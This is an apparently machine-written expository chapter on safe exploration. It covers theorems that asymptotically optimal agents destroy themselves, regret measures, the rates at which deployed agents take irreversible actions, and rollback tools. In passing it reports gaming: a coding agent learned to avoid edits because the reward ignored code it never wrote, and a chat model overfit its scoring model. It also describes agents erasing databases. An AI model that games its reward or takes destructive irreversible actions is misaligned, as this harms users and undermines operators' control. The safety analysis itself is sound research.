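Theorists have found several agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The Thompson sampling agent described earlier keeps testing hypotheses under which it could do better. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a gradually falling threshold, and Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. According to Cohen and colleagues, all three agents are eventually destroyed or incapacitated, even in a world where the No Heaven assumption fails.

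### Why this is worse than the known problem with traps

Theorists already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in communicating environments (which Cohen and colleagues call ergodic) fall into traps in environments that have them. The demand for low regret might have been the cause, since it compares the agent with a policy that never made its mistakes.

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement because it drops this comparison. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because even this weaker requirement leads to the agent's destruction. The exploration that guarantees optimality everywhere else destroys the agent, though the agent can still satisfy the requirement afterwards.

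They find it understandable that theorists assume agents can recover from their mistakes, because an agent's prospects are so poor otherwise. But they warn that results resting on this assumption may be a bad guide to practice. A wrong assumption about the kind of random noise often makes an algorithm perform only slightly worse. But an algorithm designed on the assumption that no mistake is fatal may fail catastrophically when some are, because it was built to disregard that risk.

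Cohen and colleagues chose such a general setting because a theorem covering only MDPs with finitely many states would leave room to hope that the danger would disappear as AI improved, much as one expects better self-driving cars to crash less. They think the general result suggests that the problem is fundamental. A more capable agent would face the same choice if it had to succeed in every computable world, but it could have better reasons to rule out many of those worlds.

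### An agent that stops exploring

AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed, starts with a prior over all computable worlds and follows the plan with the highest expected value under its current beliefs. Such an agent is called *Bayes-optimal*. AIXI doesn't try to succeed in every world, and it isn't asymptotically optimal. It may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable, given their theorem, and illustrate it with a small example.

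The agent has two actions. The safe one always pays 1/2. The risky one pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the risky action never starts paying, and a probability of

1 / (2(i + 1)(i + 2))

to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. That is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and 1/2 for all the starting steps together. The discount factor is 0.9.

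If the agent always plays safe, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the risky action once, at step 0. With a probability of 1/4 it finds that the action already pays, and it then earns 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action, which leaves a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore early in its life.

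Now suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103, and only 1/103 remains for all the later starting steps. Even if we assume that another attempt would earn the maximum in every one of those remaining cases, its expected value is at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455.

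This is below 0.5, so the agent never tries again. A single failure at any later step from step 9 onward would also end its exploration. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, would stop for good after a failure at step 999 or later.

The agent avoids wasting steps but accepts a small risk of missing something good forever. If the risky action started giving a reward of 1 at step 101, the agent would keep earning 1/2 per step forever, and its regret would grow in proportion to time. After the failure at step 100, it assigns a probability of about 1% to this kind of outcome, so it expects to lose about 0.005 units of reward per step in the long run. It can't be asymptotically optimal, because that would require doing well even in those unlikely worlds.

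In this example, the agent loses only one step's reward by taking the risky action. If the action could also destroy the agent, stopping would be even easier to justify. One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

Bayes-optimality doesn't guarantee a sensible balance between learning and safety, though. Cohen has pointed out that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior that covers all computable worlds. With one prior the agent may explore recklessly, and with another it may be so cautious that it never lifts its left arm, like the paranoid agent in Kosoy's example. This is one reason Cohen and colleagues would rather leave exploration to a mentor.

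### How much the theorem covers

No real machine can meet the theorem's requirement for the agent. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* notes that no computable policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. This is because, for any program that chooses between two actions, some environment contains a copy of the program, uses it to predict the next action, and gives a reward of 1 only for the other action. If the program chooses at random, the environment can withhold the reward from whichever action is more likely. In both cases the program does permanently worse than it could, so it isn't even weakly optimal.

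The argument is still relevant to real agents, because the proof uses only a few look-alike worlds for each dangerous routine. Suppose a designer wants an agent to do well in a limited set of worlds. The set contains the real world, where each run of the midnight script has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, and 100 look-alikes. Heaven begins after one run in the first look-alike, after two runs in the second, and so on up to 100. To do well in all of the look-alikes, the agent has to run the script 100 times in the real world, which it has a 37% chance of surviving. If the set contains only the real world and the first look-alike, one run is enough, and the agent has a 99% chance of surviving. The danger of thorough exploration therefore depends on which look-alikes the designer includes.

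Most people would exclude nearly all of these worlds. In a discussion of the theorem, one reader objected that the class of all computable worlds includes some where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that a person who knows they won't change doesn't need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that one can only be "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Both have a point. Someone considering a drug with unknown side effects does face that choice, but a sensible agent doesn't need to erase a database repeatedly to check whether the next attempt has a very good outcome.

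The theorem also doesn't establish when destruction will come. An agent could follow a fixed manual for a million years, then start to explore, and still be asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on any finite period. An operator who plans to run an agent for three years can't derive a probability of disaster from the theorem without knowing the actual values of ε and the number of dangerous attempts in those three years.

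"Incapacitated" also covers very different outcomes. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a huge amount of capacity if it lost every means of self-destruction. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-harm. But they wouldn't call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. The maintenance agent might resemble the chess program in this respect, since it can still restart servers and install updates if the operator keeps the agent's own machines out of its reach.

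An event can also become inaccessible in the formal sense because the danger shrinks. Suppose engineers improve the safeguards after every run of the script and the risk halves each time, as it did for the sequence of learners in the layered condition. The risk eventually falls below any fixed positive ε, so this route to destruction counts as inaccessible, even though nobody would call the agent incapacitated.

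The same two possibilities apply to every other event. An agent that explored as thoroughly as the theorem assumes would eventually erase the customer database unless erasure became inaccessible. The operator could make it inaccessible by withdrawing a permission or keeping a backup that the agent can't touch. The theorem also applies to welcome events, such as the agent finding a better way to run the servers, but it doesn't determine which event comes first. The agent could destroy itself early, which would make most other events inaccessible.

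No Heaven is the easiest assumption to accept. A designer could make it fail by promising the agent nearly maximal reward forever, and an agent that recognised the promise could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues point out that this would amount to freezing its policy. The maintenance agent might reach this condition by accident, since its reward is the share of requests answered, which can't exceed 100%. If it knew this and knew that its servers would keep answering every request, it would have no reason to run the script.

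### Exploration that a model supports

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized the theorem for an AI alignment newsletter. He wrote that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore a great deal because it can never rule out that cutting off its own arm at the next step would bring maximal reward forever. Shah thought it rather unlikely that destroying the agent would become physically impossible, so he expected that the agent would usually be destroyed. He also agreed with Cohen and colleagues that an agent can't explore without ever making a serious mistake unless it has a mentor who already knows how to avoid them.

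But Shah thought that some exploration can be safe. An agent with a good model of the world can look for actions that have uncertain results but that it is confident will do no permanent harm. Shah's example was trying a new food without knowing whether it will taste good, but being quite confident that it isn't poisonous. Shah noted that this differs from the usual meaning of exploration in reinforcement learning and suggested calling it "model-based exploration".

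This is compatible with the theorem, because an agent that explores only in this way isn't asymptotically optimal. It never cuts off its arm, so it fails in the world where doing so leads to Heaven. Its safety depends on whether its confidence is justified. Someone with an undiagnosed nut allergy may be as confident that a new dish is safe as everyone else at the table.

*Musings on Exploration*, a forum post about decision theory, gives a reason to expect such confidence to be justified fairly often. The post argues against endless exploration on much the same grounds as the theorem, and lists actions an agent shouldn't take just to learn from them, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own code with random bits. It then argues that an agent can usually find evidence of a real trap without triggering it. For example, an agent can learn about nuclear weapons from small tests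 and models. A world in which one particular action triggers an otherwise invisible law of nature needs a longer description than a world without that law, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses gives it a low probability.

The same reasoning makes strange Heavens improbable, so a Bayes-optimal agent can ignore most of the look-alike worlds in the proof. An asymptotically optimal agent can't ignore them, because its guarantee must hold even in the least likely world. A reply to the post argued that evidence doesn't always arrive in time, because some simple hypotheses predict everything correctly until a critical moment and then fail, and no earlier observation would warn the agent. The reply recommended that the agent let a person decide at such moments.

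### Limits in time and limits in the discount factor

Jessica Taylor, the critic in the favourable-world debate, proposed giving up asymptotic optimality for large decisions such as steering a civilisation, though Taylor thought it could suit bounded problems. Taylor did not expect any agent that achieved it to be both useful and reasonably likely to avoid very bad outcomes. Taylor preferred something closer to AIXI, with a fixed prior and no guarantee of doing well in a broad class of worlds, but admitted that the right prior seems hard to specify.

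Kosoy agreed that the usual definition gives away most of the value, but blamed the kind of limit it uses. Asymptotic optimality keeps the discount factor γ fixed and lets time run on, so it judges the agent from wherever it has ended up. Kosoy would judge the agent from its first step and let γ approach 1, so that the agent cares about an ever longer future. For each γ, the loss is

V*(start) − V^π(start),

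and it should go to zero as γ approaches 1. An agent that destroys itself on the first step passes the test in time, but here it loses everything it could have had.

Suppose an agent earns nothing for 1,000 steps while it explores, and then earns 1 per step forever. Its loss is 1 − γ^1000, which is 63% for γ = 0.999 and only 1% for γ = 0.99999, so the loss from exploring approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient. If there is also a 10% chance that the agent falls into a trap while exploring and earns nothing afterwards, the loss never falls below 10%, however patient the agent is.

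Kosoy's criterion also lets the agent know γ in advance and use a different policy for each value. For any particular γ, the agent can explore for a while and then stop, so the criterion doesn't require a single agent to try everything infinitely often. In the example with the risky action, exploring stays worthwhile for much longer when γ = 0.999 than when γ = 0.9. A patient enough agent would discover the true starting step, whatever it is.

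But the new limit doesn't remove the conflict between the real world and its look-alikes. In the real world, running the midnight script has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. In the first look-alike, running it once leads to Heaven. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until it runs the script, so an agent that succeeds in the look-alike must also run the script in the real world, where it loses about 1% of its value for any γ. No agent can therefore meet Kosoy's criterion in both worlds, although an agent can meet the requirement under the usual definition by ruining itself.

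Kosoy therefore has to restrict the set of worlds in which the agent must succeed, and so looked for a general feature of our world that makes its traps avoidable. Taylor would give the strange worlds very little weight in the prior and accept that the agent may do badly in them. Either way, the designer has to give the agent some knowledge of which worlds are plausible before it starts to explore.

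## Whether deployed agents are the learners the theory describes

The learner in regret theory keeps learning from one unbroken run of experience. Most AI agents deployed in 2026 are language models connected to tools. Their developers usually train them and then freeze their *weights*, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If the maintenance agent were a typical product, it would differ from the theoretical learner as follows.

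| | Learner in regret theory | Typical language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | One run without restarts | Many simulated tasks with resets, then many separate live tasks |
| Learning | Continues throughout the run | Weights stay fixed in use, while context and stored notes change |
| Exploration | Built into the algorithm | Mostly during training |
| Number of agents | One | Many copies of one model |
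| Rewards that count | All of them, from the first step | Mainly those after training |

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers train coding agents such as the software company Cursor's Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for a later version, Composer 2.5, as for Composer 2. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer, complains that a language model's "weights never change" once it is talking to people.

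### Why the dispute might be idle

These differences suggest that whether the world is communicating hardly matters for such agents. Regret bounds and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues both concern agents that try actions to learn from the results. An agent with fixed weights has little reason to do that. It doesn't need to erase a database to learn that doing so is bad, because its training text includes accounts by people who did. In Kosoy's terms, an earlier layer of learners fell into the traps, and the agent inherits their records. It did its own exploring in simulation, where a wrecked machine was restored for the next episode.

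The argument is right that a frozen agent need not try everything, but such an agent also loses the regret guarantee. A fixed policy that earns 0.01 less per step than the best policy has regret 0.01·T after T steps, which is linear in T. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap at each step, experience will not lower that chance.

Training with resets can also teach an agent that permanent damage is no worse than giving up. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1 if the agent completes its task and 0 otherwise. An agent that erases the database gets 0, the same as one that gives up. The robots in Shaik and Venkataraman's experiments did learn from resets to keep objects on the table, but dropping an object also made them fail the task. If an agent can complete its task while destroying something the reward omits, training does not discourage the destruction.

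### New situations and stored memory

An agent can take an untested action without meaning to learn from it. If the maintenance agent must run one of two scripts with meaningless names, it has no basis for choosing between them, whether or not its weights are fixed. Training on more human text does not help if none of it describes this company's scripts. The Heaven-or-Hell calculation does not depend on the agent wanting to explore.

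Even training on records of the same job may not be enough to prevent errors. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service model that can issue refunds and cancel orders for a food-delivery company. They used past conversations, mostly those of GPT-5.4, the commercial model it was to replace. On 559 simulated cases, training raised the model's success rate from 79% to 93%. But the rate of confirmed faults in its conversations also rose, from 5.59% to 6.42%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues explain that imitating past conversations doesn't teach a model to avoid errors that appear only once it acts on its own.

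Fixed weights also don't rule out learning. UCRL2's program never changes either, only its counts of what has happened. A language-model agent can do something similar with notes. If it records that a script deleted a test database and avoids that script the next day, it has learned as far as regret is concerned, because regret depends on what the agent does, not on where it stores its knowledge. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, however, says in the interview that added context changes the model's state but doesn't count as learning.

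*A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that is much closer to the theoretical learner than a frozen chatbot is. Built on the language model GLM-5.1, it proposes strategies for a recommendation service, tests them on live users and stores the outcomes in a tree of past experiments. It refines promising strategies and tries alternatives when improvement stalls or a strategy breaks a safety limit. Human experts can block a strategy that threatens the whole system, but they don't judge whether it will work.

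### The developer and its copies as one learner

A developer may also retrain its model on logs of the model's use. The developer and all running copies then form a single learner, which acts through the copies and changes when the developer releases new weights. Its training has no fixed end. Three products show how quickly such a learner can update when the developer uses reinforcement learning.

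| Product | Time between versions | Measured results |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, code suggestions (2025) | 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Cursor Composer, coding agent (2026) | As little as 5 hours | Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% |
| Meta's chat characters (2024–2025) | About a month | 7 of 8 versions raised engagement |

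Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the most direct case. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

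so the model should show it when p is above 25%. The method needs some randomness in what the model does, so users receive its experiments. A bad one costs them a keystroke, which makes Tab an easy case for learning by trial and error. The developers note that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

Composer can do more damage, because it edits files and runs commands. Its developers turn users' responses into rewards, use them to adjust the model's weights, and test the new version before release. At one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The developers noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues report that users typically respond within an hour of an edit, so this feedback would miss a fault that first destroys data six months later.

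Meta kept more of the exploration away from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that were trained by generating new replies to saved conversations. Other models, trained on human preferences, scored the replies. Meta then typically gave a new version to 10% of users for a week and compared their engagement with that of another 10%. The largest gains were 8.8% on a measure of how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% on a measure of how much they used them.

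One version failed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The scoring model rated its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of user conversations but only 43.7% of internal ones, which suggested that the version had overfit to the scoring model. The weekly test limited how many people received the failed version, but a week of engagement data can't show whether a conversation did someone lasting harm.

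Treating the fleet as one learner makes the theory more relevant. After one company loses its database, the model can learn to protect other companies' databases, just as people can learn from one person's death that a mushroom is poisonous. As long as undamaged customers remain, the fleet can return to a good rate of reward, so its regret may be sublinear even though the first company never gets its data back.

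But the copies go on making the same mistake until the next update. Suppose 1,000 copies of the maintenance agent each act every ten seconds and receive new weights every five hours. Together they take 1.8 million steps between updates. If a faulty version destroys a database once in a million steps, the fleet loses 1.8 databases on average before retraining can help. If it does so once in 10,000 steps, the fleet loses about 180. Safety arguments that rely on online training to correct a model have to allow for this delay.

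Shared faults also make losses happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has a 1% chance of losing its data this year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies lose their data. If all the copies share one fault, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 companies lose their data. The expected loss is ten companies in both cases, so expected regret doesn't distinguish between them. But when the shared fault strikes, none of the 1,000 companies is left undamaged to help with repairs, whereas most of them are when failures are independent.

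Correlated errors can also affect the retraining. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model that judges its own answers may reinforce its confident mistakes, so they used a different model to inspect live conversations and had a person approve each release. They trained the customer-service model on corrections of its own failures, without reinforcement learning. After five rounds, its fault rate had fallen from 6.42% to 1.97%, and user satisfaction had gone from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above.

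Developers also keep the previous version in case a new one fails. They can restore the old weights exactly, but this doesn't undo the messages the new version sent or the refunds it paid. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes an assistant that recommends over-the-counter medicines. Its developers periodically retrain it on cases it handled badly, which may help the next patient but not one who has already taken the wrong medicine.

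### A world too big to revisit

Some researchers think regret theory misdescribes the world as well as the learner. Javed and Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024), as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, had made the related point that an agent that is part of the world can't hold an exact model of it, because the model would have to include the whole agent. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) develops this into a formal setting in which the agent is smaller than its environment however much capacity it has.

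Such an agent has to treat different situations as the same. The same observation then leads to different results at different times, so the world may seem to change its rules even if it doesn't. Baumann and colleagues add that other agents produce the same effect when they learn. On this view, a good agent keeps adapting rather than settling on a final policy.

Under the big world view, any regret bound that grows with the number of states S is almost uninformative. A server with 100 yes-or-no settings has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Regret over T steps can't exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of order D·S·√(AT) is informative only once T exceeds D²S²A, which here is at least 10⁶⁰ steps. UCRL2 would also learn almost nothing from its counts, because nearly every state it visited would be new.

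*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* gives the *Platonic representation hypothesis* as the opposing view. According to this hypothesis, larger networks converge on the same simple description of reality. If so, a large enough agent might recognise that most of the 10³⁰ states are alike in every way that matters.

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies an agent that sorts all possible histories into a limited number of *agent states*, such as "customer waiting" and "no customer". Its regret bound depends on the number of agent states, rather than the number of states in the world, and on how much value the agent loses by treating different histories alike. If the agent loses nothing, the bound grows roughly as T to the power 4/5. This means slower learning than the usual bound, which grows as the square root of T, but regret is still sublinear.

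The bound nevertheless contains an assumption about recovery. Let λ be the long-run average reward of a reference policy, and λ(h, T) its expected average over T steps after history h. The policy's *reward averaging time* is the smallest number τ for which

|λ(h, T) − λ| ≤ τ/T

for every history h and every T. "Every history" includes those in which the agent has already erased the database. A careful policy earns 0.99 per step from the start but 0 after an erasure, so the left side stays at 0.99 while the right side shrinks towards zero. No finite τ works, and the bound places no limit on regret relative to that policy.

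Dong and colleagues also compare their agent with all policies whose averaging time is below a chosen limit. With the erase command available, the only policies below the limit are those that earn nothing in the long run, such as one that erases the database at once, so an agent can match them without earning anything in the long run either. In their own example, a service station loses customers if it works slowly, but its reputation depends only on the last dozen people it served, so a dozen quick jobs repair any damage.

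### Deviation regret

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2025), Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues proposed giving up MDPs for agents in a big world. They argue that it is unrealistic to assume agents can revisit states, since a reader can never return to the state they were in before reading a sentence. Taken alone, this argument repeats the thermodynamic objection, which effective reversibility answers. The big world view adds a harder problem because the agent may not know which differences between two situations matter.

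In their framework, the environment gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history and action. Nothing need ever repeat. Each new history in effect puts the agent in a new world, and the agent's task is to act well in the worlds it actually reaches. A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to the agent's policy π, such as "always use this other policy". If h_{t−1} is the agent's actual history before step t and G_t the discounted reward over the next H steps, the deviation regret is

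(1/T) · Σ over t of ( E[G_t | h_{t−1}, φ(π)] − E[G_t | h_{t−1}, π] ).

At each step, the formula measures how much more the agent would earn with a deviation than without it, starting from its current state. An agent does well if the average of these differences goes to zero or below for every deviation in a chosen set.

Elelimy and colleagues illustrate the difference between deviation regret and ordinary regret with two states. Staying put gives a reward of 2 per step in the first state and 1 in the second, and switching gives −10. With γ = 0.5, staying in the first state forever is worth 4. Once an agent has switched, staying in the second state is worth 2, while going back is worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8. The agent therefore accumulates no further deviation regret by staying, although it would have done better never to leave the first state. If γ is above 11/12, going back is worth more than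 staying, so an agent that stays does accumulate deviation regret.

The measure can therefore detect a failure to repair damage, but irreparable damage barely affects it. Suppose a server earns 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and the agent erases the database at step 1,000. Measured from each of the last steps before the erasure, the deviation "never run that command" would have saved up to 100 units of discounted reward, which adds up to about 10,000 over those steps. After a million steps, the average is 0.01 per step and still falling, whereas ordinary regret is 0.999 per step.

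Elelimy and colleagues consider the objection that their measure lets an agent settle where it can learn nothing. They suggest slowly lengthening the horizon H, so that the agent eventually has a reason to leave. This helps if there is a way out. If there isn't, they hold that the agent is doing the best it can in the world it is in.

They defend this with an example in which an agent first chooses between two doors. One leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and the other leads to endless games of Go against a strong player. An agent that knows nothing about the doors deserves no credit for picking the easy game. This is fair for a blind choice, but an agent that had documentation for its two scripts and didn't read it would have the same deviation regret after the disaster as an agent that had no documentation.

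In their experiment, they trained ten agents with a standard algorithm to control a simulated swimmer that was never reset. All ten improved at first but had stopped learning by 20 million steps. Deviation regret captures this kind of failure well. It was positive because the agents' own earlier policies would have earned more from the same situations. Restoring saved weights could repair these failures.

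Elelimy and colleagues also prove that an agent can estimate its deviation regret from a single run if it takes every action with probability at least c at every step. For the maintenance agent, those actions include the command that erases the database. Even if c is one in a million, the agent would almost certainly run that command within 10 million steps. A smaller c is safer but makes the estimate less reliable, because the method may multiply a single observed return by as much as 1/c^H, which is 10²⁰ when c = 0.01 and H = 10. The operator can avoid the danger by removing the command from the agent's permissions, since the theorem then requires the agent to try only the remaining actions.

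## How often deployed agents take actions that cannot be undone

The values used so far for p, the chance per step that an agent enters a trap, were made up for illustration. An operator needs a measured value, because a guarantee is informative only while T is far below 1/p. The closest published evidence is counts of irreversible actions, including harmless ones.

### One action in 125

The largest count comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to access Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command, looking up a record or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude classify each call from its context.

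Claude judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. In 73% of the calls, a person seemed to be involved in some way.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. But some customers may review an agent's work later, which the sample would not show. Claude also could not tell whether an action had real effects. Anthropic does not know whether anyone executed the financial trades Claude ordered, and believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

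The sample covers one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of it is software engineering, where people routinely keep old versions of their work. Long jobs with many small edits contribute more calls than short ones, so the 0.8% is a share of actions, not of deployments.

Another problem is that Claude saw each call in isolation, although the order of actions can determine whether a loss is permanent. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a test task in which a software project's history contains leaked passwords, along with colleagues' unfinished work that is not on any current branch. To remove the passwords, the agent has to discard old versions, which permanently destroys the unfinished work unless the agent first puts it back on a branch. Someone who saw only the clean-up command could not tell whether the agent had saved the work first.

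### Long tasks

Small percentages add up. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of n calls included at least one irreversible action would be

1 − 0.992^n.

The chance of at least one irreversible action is about 55% over 100 calls and 98% over 500. Tasks can be this long. Zhuang and colleagues ran seven models on 82 engineering assignments, and the models averaged between 50 and 337 events per assignment, counting both outputs and tool calls.

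Real calls are not independent, though. Suppose one agent in ten sends emails with 8% of its calls, and the other nine never do anything irreversible. If all ten are equally active, the average is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of 100-call tasks include an irreversible action, because only the agent that sends emails takes any. An operator therefore can't learn much about a particular agent from the average, and would learn more from a list of what their own agent has permission to do.

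### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

Most emails to customers do no damage, so sending them is irreversible but not a trap. As a rough estimate,

p = 0.008 × m × c,

where m is the share of irreversible actions that are mistakes and c is the share of those mistakes that are very costly. Anthropic's study gives neither number. If both are 1%, p is about 1 in 1.25 million, and a maintenance agent that acts every ten seconds would enter a trap about once in 145 days. If both are 10%, p is 1 in 12,500, and the agent would last about 35 hours on average. The 0.8% figure is compatible with either. The true p could also be higher than the formula suggests, because some permanent losses come from sequences of calls that each look reversible.

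Anthropic also had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 to 10, based on how bad the consequences could be if something went wrong. Moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. These scores help identify where a mistake would matter, but they don't measure how often agents make mistakes.

### What the tools make possible

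Waghmare and Sufi examined what agents' tools can do. Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to software and services. In their draft labels, 115 tools (21.5%) are in the least reversible class, which includes disclosing information and destroying data beyond recovery. Another 333 tools change nothing, so the 115 make up 56.7% of the 203 tools that do change something.

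This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because the share of tools that can take irreversible actions can differ from how often agents use them. If an agent has one tool for reading files and one for sending emails, half of its tools take irreversible actions, but it may read 500 files for every email it sends. The registry also labels each tool by its broadest effect, unless a specific rule identifies a milder use. Waghmare and Sufi describe their counts as judgements, not measured rates.

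The share of tools rated irreversible also depends a great deal on who does the rating. In the review described earlier, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were more severe. The draft labels said that 31 tools allowed exact restoration. The review covered all 31, but the reviewer gave that rating to only two tools.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on what happens after it. In the text-file experiments described earlier, Waghmare and Sufi tried a third method, which undoes the agent's edit only if nobody has changed the file since. The table compares all three methods.

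| After the agent's edit | Write back the saved copy | Undo only if the file is unchanged | Merge the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

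No method both removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work in every case. When two people have changed the same line, someone has to decide what that line should contain.

Git, the program that most software developers use to record versions of their work, has a similar weakness. A common command for undoing work removes whichever version is latest. In the experiments, a colleague had added a version after the agent's, so the command removed the colleague's version from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file survived on disk.

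Even closing a browser tab can't be labeled simply as reversible or irreversible, because the result depends on the browser and the page. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three browsers.

### Making software environments communicating

Developers can make part of an agent's environment communicating by saving a snapshot before the agent starts, provided the agent can always restore the snapshot and can never delete it. Within the part of the world that the snapshot covers, the agent can then get back from any state it reaches.

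AgentRewind, built by Zhuang and colleagues, records the agent's working files and the text in the model's context each time the model decides what to do next. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint, and the system restores both the files and the text. The agent carries back a summary of what went wrong, so it keeps its knowledge while its environment returns to an earlier state, as learning with resets requires.

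On the 82 assignments, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. It was only 43.9% when Zhuang and colleagues left out the restoration of files and 51.2% when they left out the summaries of failed attempts, so both were important.

In one task, a model had to leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged, but it overwrote them by running a program with the wrong setting. Without rewinding, it made new damaged files that behaved correctly but did not match the originals, and it failed the task. With rewinding, it recovered the original files, kept its earlier repairs and ran the program with the right setting.

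Being able to go back does not ensure that an agent will succeed. Zhuang and colleagues also continued each of 50 failed runs with and without rewinding. The agent completed the task in 30% of cases with rewinding and 8% without it. The tests told the agent which requirement it had failed to meet, but outside a test, an agent may not find out that it needs to go back.

Planarian, a system described by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, extends the idea to services outside the agent's own machine. It takes snapshots of local files and running programs, and records a *compensating action* for each change to a remote service. For a database, this involves three steps:

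1. Before the agent's command runs, Planarian saves the values that the command will change or delete.
2. It runs the command.
3. It records which entries the command affected, including any new ones.

The database carries out all three steps or none. To roll back, Planarian applies the compensating actions in reverse order and then restores the local snapshot. In tests on system and database administration, all of this added only 1% to 3% to task time. A maintenance agent that works only on files and a database could therefore satisfy the assumption that it can recover from its mistakes while slowing down only slightly.

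### Where rollback stops

The Planarian prototype can compensate only for database commands. It also assumes that nobody else changes or reads the same data, which would exclude most customer databases. AgentRewind restores only the agent's working files and cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

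Rolling back can cause new damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent that returns to an earlier checkpoint may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Restoring the agent's records does not reverse the first payment, so the customer pays twice.

Planarian rejects any request that it can't compensate for. This preserves the ability to undo actions, but it also prevents the agent from doing some useful things. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule, which blocks a call unless a good enough way to undo it is known, with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The rule helped weaker models with airline bookings, but it cut the score of one of the stronger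 models, gpt-oss-120B, from 0.455 to 0.213 in the shop. These scores measure task completion, not the harm prevented, so the rule may still be worthwhile where mistakes do serious harm.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, prove that no algorithm can fully satisfy a user's request if it conflicts with an irreversible action the agent has already taken. The proof is one line, because the result follows directly from the definition of irreversible. Better planning after the action therefore does not help. Developers have to change the tools, or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come as late as possible.

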